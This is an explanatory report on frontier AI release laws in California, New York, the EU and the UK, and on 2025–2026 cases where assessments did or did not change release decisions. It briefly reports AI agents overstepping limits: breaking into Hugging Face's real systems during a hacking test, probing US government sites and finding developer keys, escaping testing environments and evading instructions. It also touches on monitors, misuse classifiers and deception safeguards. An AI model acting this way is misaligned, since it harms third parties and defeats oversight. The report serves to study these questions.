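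A council that can meet only some of the conditions should probably prioritise starting early and having a checker who can delay the decision. If it has already sold the building, interviews and publication will come too late to save the day centre. If nobody can delay the vote, council leaders can ignore what the interviews reveal. But no study has tested the conditions separately, so the ratings below are judgements about how well the evidence shows that each one helps an assessment inform a decision.

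| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An early start | Late assessments in Wales; passport tests that Bamberger and Mulligan found came after the assessment | Fairly strong that lateness closes off options; moderate that an early start changes decisions |
| An author or checker who does not own the policy | The two US departments; the Nimrod adviser who had not read the reports | Moderate, if the checker has real authority |
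| A written answer from the decision-maker | Departments' replies to Gibson about overdue reviews | Weak |
| Evidence from the people affected | The Welsh bus interchange; meetings about the US visitor forms | Moderate for faults in a design; weak for budget cuts |
| Publication before the decision | Changes to the US passport after public criticism | Moderate for details; weak for the choice of policy |
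| Someone able to send the decision back | US courts and environmental statements; bills that went ahead after the Regulatory Policy Committee had rated their assessments red | Moderate for a power to delay; weak for advice alone |
| A check afterwards | The published backlog of UK reviews; the trial of the US visitor forms | Moderate that publicity gets reviews done; weak that reviews improve later decisions |

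## What must frontier AI developers assess before release?

Frontier AI developers assess their own models, much as councils assess their own policies. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have laws on these assessments in force, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws largely let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The two American laws mainly require a company to publish a safety policy and follow it, while the European law also requires it to reduce the risks it finds.

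### How a developer's own process works

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. In these published documents, a company sets out which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do about them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protection or a halt. When the company releases a model, it describes the tests, results and safeguards in a report called a system card.

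In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It set two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reached High for biological and chemical weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat.

Staff began with automated tests, which they could run often, and moved on to slower work with experts if they needed a clearer answer. Consider a hypothetical trial in which 80 novices plan a laboratory procedure, 40 using the model and 40 using only the internet. If 12 people in the model group and three in the internet group produced a workable plan, that would suggest the model had helped meaningfully. If the results were five and three, it would be much harder to tell, and the definition set no numerical threshold.

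The results went to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own staff, which judged whether the model had reached a threshold. OpenAI could still release a model that reached the High threshold if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. These could include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, using software to detect attempts to get around the refusals, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The group reviewed a second report on these safeguards. A model that reached the Critical threshold needed safeguards during development too.

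The Safety Advisory Group advised OpenAI's leaders, who made the decision and could reject the advice, although a board committee could overrule them. Nobody outside the company had to agree. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly.

Other companies used different thresholds and gave the decision to different people. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" and designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached one. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of its models internally. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. Companies revise these policies often, so anyone judging a release needs the version that applied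 at the time.

Lawmakers borrowed heavily from these policies. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that the major developers already published frameworks, but found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the EU's rules with what leading companies had promised or were already doing.

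### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take nearly four months to perform that many.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires only "large" developers to write a framework or report on their risk assessments. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors but had only $100 million in sales could train a model as dangerous as a large developer's and escape these duties. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses,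 but the law's penalty clause covers only large developers.

The harms are narrow and extreme. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
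- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

If a model seriously injured 200 people by giving them dangerous medical advice in separate conversations, this would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Nor would a model systematically ranking disabled job applicants last. A developer can therefore comply fully with the law without asking most of the questions in an equality impact assessment.

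A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews all this when deciding whether to release a model. It must review the framework at least once a year. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which it can do in a system card.

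The company can publish the summaries on the day of release, so the law gives outsiders no chance to comment beforehand. It can also remove details to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Under SB 53, a company may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and normally share the reports with their directors every quarter. Employees' reports could be more useful than the published summary, because these employees can see what the company left out of it.

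Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much every 26 minutes. A single fine would give it little reason to delay a release by even a day, though it might still fear the publicity or fines for several violations.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment that largely rewrote it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill that the legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The amended law does not include this ban, which was the bill's strongest rule. It also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts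 and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The remaining provisions closely follow California's law, often word for word. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It differs in a few ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, which may make vague promises harder to defend. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act lets the attorney general sue but gives members of the public no right to do so.

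The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, but the section gives officials no power to refuse a filing because they think a model is dangerous.

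The regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It has since opened registration, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York's requirements may grow without another vote in the legislature.

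Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires an independent third party to audit AI companies' safety practices, under a law signed on 6 July 2026 (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). California and New York instead require a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved with a particular model. A developer could apparently meet the requirement about involvement by reporting that no outside assessor took part, unless its own framework had promised otherwise.

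### Does federal law override the states?

No federal law yet requires frontier AI developers to assess their models before release. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the agencies would need a court to strike them down or Congress to replace them.

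The federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models (Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models*). Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state laws, including a House draft in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and a Senate draft in September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the mixture of state laws to survive November's elections, although the new Congress could produce a federal standard. If it does, California's SB 53 will not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

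### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models and gives its regulator more power. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can designate other models too. The Act has no revenue test, so the start-up with $100 million in sales would have to assess its model before selling it in Europe.

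Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching them. Developers that already had models on the European market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice written by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary and the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and show their compliance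 in another way.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety process. A company starts with a framework that defines tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier needs, and who is responsible for what. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This is useful because a company that expects to reach a dangerous tier has time to build the safeguards first.

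While developing the model, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time the computing power used in training doubles. Before putting the model on the market, it must complete a full assessment. This has four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence such as past incidents and research.
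3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its framework.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks. According to ASIS International, the Commission's examples of systemic risk include risks to fundamental rights. A developer might therefore have to consider large-scale discrimination, which neither American law requires.

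The company sends the results to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report before the model goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office also receives the framework without redactions. It may have only a week to read a new framework before release, because the company can confirm the framework two weeks before release and then take five business days to hand it over.

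After release, the company must keep monitoring the model. At least once a year, it must check whether it followed its framework, record any failures and the reasons for them, and plan how to correct them.

Developers can release a model without the AI Office's approval. But if the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require a company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

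### The United Kingdom

The UK seems to have no law that specifically requires developers to assess frontier models before release. The government's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but only by agreement with the companies, and it cannot stop a release. General laws still apply. For example, a developer that uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must write a data protection impact assessment.

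The public sector equality duty can apply later, when a public body decides to use the model. A council that wanted a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit would have to consider whether it worked for disabled tenants, and after *Bridges* it could not rely on the supplier's assurances alone. But the council would be assessing its own use of a finished product. It could refuse to buy the chatbot, but it would have little influence over how an American company had trained the model behind it.

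### The rules side by side

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | No specific law |
| Which models? | Over 10²⁶ operations; risk reports only from developers with revenue above $500 million | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | Those that companies agree to have tested |
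| When is the assessment due? | Summary by the day of release | Summary by the day of release | Full assessment and report before release | By agreement |
| Who writes it? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The Institute reports on its own tests |
| Which harms? | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same as California | Four named risks, plus any other systemic risks | No fixed list |
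| Who sees it? | The public sees a summary | The public sees a summary | The AI Office sees the Model Report | The Institute and the developer |
| What is public? | The framework and summaries of the results | The framework and summaries of the results | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | No requirement |
| Is internal use covered? | Regular confidential summaries to the state | Regular confidential summaries to the state | Some testing during development | No requirement |
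| Can anyone block release? | The Act gives nobody this power | Not on safety grounds | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### Duties to assess, publish and act

The EU requires the assessment directly. California and New York require it indirectly, by making large developers publish a framework, comply with it, and summarise the assessments they carry out under it. England's equality duty, by contrast, requires consideration of equality but not a written assessment.

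The American laws require large developers to publish more. Anyone can read a developer's framework and its summary of the results. In Europe the AI Office gets a much fuller report, but under the Code a company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Researchers in Europe may therefore learn more about a model from the documents California requires than from those the EU requires.

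The duty to act on the results is weakest in the United States. Suppose two companies find that their models could help a novice make a dangerous virus. One has promised in its framework not to release such a model until outside experts have tested the safeguards, while the other has promised to "take appropriate steps". If both release their models without outside testing, the first has broken the law in California, but the second probably has not. This gives companies a reason to make their commitments vaguer when they next revise their frameworks.

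A company can be only so vague. It must describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, it must not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, and critics can compare its framework with its competitors'. But it can also change the framework, and California and New York both give it 30 days after a significant change to publish the change and the reasons for it. Read literally, this would let a company relax a threshold on Monday, release the model on Friday and publish the new threshold three weeks later. The summary it had to publish on Friday might reveal the change, but the public would still learn of it too late to object.

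Under the Code's firmer rule, a signatory may go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. The company writes the criteria for acceptable risk too, but must justify them to the AI Office, which can challenge them.

There is a reasonable case for leaving thresholds to developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A specific biology test written into law in 2024 would probably be outdated by now. But legislators could let experts choose the test and still decide who must approve the result. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on giving an outsider the power to refuse approval.

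### Use inside the company

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. Employees might use it to write the company's software for months, and meanwhile it could get around the company's controls, or a thief could steal its weights. Under the two American laws, this internal use does not count as deploying the model, so the company does not yet have to publish anything about it.

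In California and New York, a large developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the regulator must agree to the change. Both states keep the summaries secret, even from people who make freedom of information requests. This is understandable, since a description of how a model got around its controls could help someone repeat it, but it means a few state officials are the only outsiders certain to see the summaries.

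Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, starts using it for its own research in February and releases it in August. California should receive about two confidential summaries before the public hears anything. In Europe, the Code requires lighter tests along the way, but the company does not have to complete the full assessment until shortly before August. By then its researchers will have relied on the model for six months, and its sales staff may have promised it to customers.

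## Do risk assessments change decisions about releasing AI models?

Risk assessments sometimes change release decisions. In 2025 and 2026 developers added safeguards, held models back and stopped training runs after tests gave worrying results. They also released models before publishing an assessment, gave testers less time, and rewrote limits that their models were approaching. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, so outsiders can often see that a company changed its plans but not whether an assessment was the reason.

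### Stronger safeguards and weaker promises

In one of the better-documented cases, a risk assessment changed how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Before the release, the company ran a small trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%. For the first time, Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for such weapons, though it did not conclude that this one had. It therefore switched on protections it had designed for that level of danger, including software that blocks dangerous conversations and tighter security for the model's weights.

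The assessment almost certainly informed this decision, because Anthropic had released its earlier models without these protections. It is harder to say whether the outcome was better. The safeguards probably turned some people away, but nobody knows whether any of them could have made a weapon.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the model as High for biological and chemical weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. South Wales Police had done the opposite with its facial recognition cameras, when a constable took a lack of evidence of bias as a sign that the cameras were not biased.

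Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. The company no longer had to protect the model's weights from theft by employees who already had access to the systems handling them. Stopping determined insiders is very hard, so the new standard may have been a more honest commitment than the old one. But a company is unlikely ever to fail a standard that it can change a week before the standard applies.

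That April, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the categories of danger its framework tracked, saying it would handle persuasion through its other policies. The original framework had barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" for persuasion after safeguards, and OpenAI had already rated several models "medium". In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its best-known promise, not to train a more powerful model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

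Companies sometimes have good reasons to move a threshold, since they wrote the early ones before they knew much about the models. But they made these changes when the old rules were about to become burdensome, and they didn't need any outsider's agreement.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking skills, to organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. On 2 June 2026 it extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). A restriction like this reduces the company's sales. Defenders plausibly benefited from a head start, but nobody can measure how many attacks it prevented.

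Later that month Anthropic launched a successor, Mythos 5, and soon suspended access to it. Faegre Drinker calls this a "federal suspension". Anthropic's own assessment, whatever it found, had not stopped the launch. The federal government evidently had some influence over the release even without a law requiring assessments.

OpenAI's decisions that summer are more informative because the company explained them. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models it was preparing to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gives two causes. In July, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that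 hosts AI models. Tests had also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability.

Critical is the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework, and the result did trigger stricter internal requirements, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI introduced a monitoring system designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered, which suggests the system was not purely for show.

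A safety framework is supposed to work like this, but the Hugging Face attack would probably have made OpenAI tighten its controls anyway. The attack also showed that assessing a model can itself cause harm, unlike filling in an equality assessment. OpenAI harmed another company while trying to measure how much harm its models could do.

Some readers quoted by Liu asked how anyone outside OpenAI could verify that it had met its own requirements. One wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. That worry is fair, because a safety pause and a failing run look much the same from outside. OpenAI said it would publish a technical report on what it had learned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

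On 25 September OpenAI halted training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. Other agents took public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause followed real incidents, so it is weak evidence that risk assessments change decisions.

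Three days later OpenAI delayed a release because of its own tests. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay held back an improvement that customers want. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

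This is probably the clearest case of a pre-release assessment changing a release, and the delay spared users a model that OpenAI's own researchers distrusted. But OpenAI might have chosen differently in a quieter month. It announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and its agents had been in the news that week, which made it a bad time to launch a riskier one.

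In the Hugging Face attack, the models did damage before OpenAI released them, so even a good assessment timed for the release date would have come too late. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

### What caused Anthropic's November delay?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing several decisions to delay or restrict the company's models. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It had also limited its employees'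 use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

News reports sometimes treated these decisions as one, but the six weeks apply to the training, and the pause on releases has no end date. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei explaining that releases were paused because the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had therefore assessed its safeguards, found them inadequate and stopped releasing models, which is good evidence that the assessment informed the decision. But the standard is the company's own judgement of what is needed, and outsiders cannot check how far short the classifiers fell.

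Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models because it first wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). He said no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

A legally required assessment is the least likely explanation. The American laws and the EU's Code mostly concern models that a company has already trained or is training, and Anthropic had not begun training this one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". He also proposes a law requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model, which suggests that no such law exists yet. The Code does require companies to forecast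 when they will reach a more dangerous tier. Such a forecast might have influenced the decision, but nobody has said that it did.

Anthropic faced plenty of public pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Voters had just shown their anger about AI in the midterm elections. Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely.

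The essay came too late to have caused the delay, which an Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned to Mills six days earlier. Pretraining should have begun in November, and the company could have decided to delay it before the protest, but it had been under pressure for months. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) links the growing pressure on the industry to cases in which models appeared to evade human instructions.

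Amodei had also been arguing for a slowdown since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. The November delay follows from that argument, so the company's own judgement seems the best explanation. But the judgement and the pressure had some of the same causes, including the summer's hacking incidents, and nobody outside Anthropic can separate their effects. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressure that isn't obvious.

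Investors may not have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though possibly for other reasons. If investors reward caution, a company has more reason to be careful, but also to describe an ordinary gap in its schedule as caution. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of their training. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle.

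Anthropic's staffing changes are harder to explain as publicity. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Reassigning people like these means giving up a lot of other work, whatever the company was planning to train in December.

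Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspected that his model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic is continuing its other research, which can improve AI in many ways while a pretraining run is on hold.

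Lifland measured how much the delay would slow AI down, but Amodei mainly wanted the time to make the weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. If Anthropic manages that by January, the six-week delay could have been well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress. It could help outsiders judge the result by publishing what it wants to achieve before January and, later, what it achieved.

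### Late reports and shorter tests

Several companies did not even publish an assessment on time in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March, in a release it called experimental, and published a short model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4, which it promoted as the world's most intelligent model, and published a model card six weeks later.

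A late card doesn't prove that a company tested late. Google might have finished its tests in early March and spent the next month editing the card. But if a company publishes nothing by the release date, outsiders cannot tell whether it did an assessment in time or whether anybody used it. OpenAI had a better reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1, which was that it had more capable models. But OpenAI decided which of its own models counted as frontier models, so it could exempt itself, much as a Welsh official could answer the screening questions so that no full assessment seemed necessary.

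California has since passed SB 53, which a large developer would probably break if it released a new frontier model today and published the model card six weeks later. The law has therefore made it easier to tell whether a company did an assessment, which is also what equality regulations have done best.

OpenAI also cut testing time for its latest models from months to days, for both staff and outside groups, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

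That could be true, because a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But automated tests find the problems that somebody thought to look for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Nobody could have found them in a week without knowing where to look. Outsiders cannot tell whether the shorter tests missed anything important in o3, because the system card would not include a danger that testers missed.

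### An alleged breach of California's law

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework. The first prominent allegation that a company had broken the law came less than six weeks after it took effect, and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Fortune, 2026).

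OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". The company said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning roughly the ability to work on its own for a long time (Fortune). It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI did assess the model, and its system card describes safeguards such as letting users choose which websites the agent may visit. The High rating may also have influenced how OpenAI released the model. But the two sides disagree about what the rating required OpenAI to do, and OpenAI published its explanation only at release, so nobody could have challenged it in advance.

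The ambiguity helped OpenAI by letting it release the model and argue about the wording afterwards. The company may well have intended the meaning it says it did, but a regulator would need to see drafts and meeting minutes to find out.

As of early December 2026, California's attorney general does not seem to have announced any finding on the allegation. The state sued OpenAI in November, but that lawsuit was over the Hugging Face attack. So it is unclear whether a company can violate SB 53 by choosing the more convenient reading of its own framework.

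In August OpenAI said that California's law should go further, although the company had lobbied against it in 2025. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI also had an extra reason to look responsible, because its models had hacked Hugging Face a month earlier.

### The resignation of David Robinson

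David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He left the company after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He wanted the sort of rigour found in nuclear power plants. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

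Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays quotations from the news site TechCrunch, he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

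OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It could also have cited its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, made only five days before his essay appeared. There is a serious case for learning from how people use a released model, because testers cannot think of everything that millions of people will try. If a chatbot gives bad cooking advice, the company can correct it the next day with little harm done, but this approach is much harder to defend if the first failure could be a successful attack on a hospital's computers.

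Robinson's view deserves some weight because he had worked on the reports for a dozen launches and knew better than almost any outsider how the company assessed its models. Equality officers in Britain gave similar inside evidence when they told auditors that they could not recall a decision-maker challenging an assessment. But people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay, while those who stay may have shares and careers to protect. Robinson also complained about haste without identifying a launch that should have gone differently.

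Some of his former colleagues seem to share his concern. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and researchers and employees told her they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Their fears show that they distrust how the companies make decisions, despite the long assessments the companies produce. The interviews don't establish how often executives have rejected a safety team's advice, and neither company publishes that figure.

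### Grading the documents

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where mistakes can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from every other framework would have scored 52%.

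The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, covers more than companies' frameworks. For the winter 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies in six areas, using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

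A low score is a reasonable warning, since a company that hasn't written down who can stop a release may not have decided who can. But a high score is weak evidence of good decisions, because a company can write an excellent policy and ignore it. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best grades in the index, and according to Johnson, models from both companies escaped their testing environments the following summer, as did models from Google and Meta. The comparison is a little unfair, because the companies with the most capable models have the most to contain. No study seems to have tested whether companies with better grades are more likely to delay a dangerous release.

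Checking the reasoning in a system card is more useful than checking that it has the right headings. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, checked the reasoning of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by comparing the results of their tests for dangerous abilities with the conclusions they drew. The models often did well on the tests, but the companies usually did not explain why those results meant the models were safe enough, especially for biological weapons and hacking.

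Suppose a company reports in a system card that its model answered 70% of a set of difficult laboratory questions correctly, while experts averaged 40%, and concludes that the model is below the threshold for helping novices make a weapon. That could be right, because answering questions is different from handling a virus. But the test was box-ticking if no score would have led the company to the opposite conclusion, so readers need to know what score would have.

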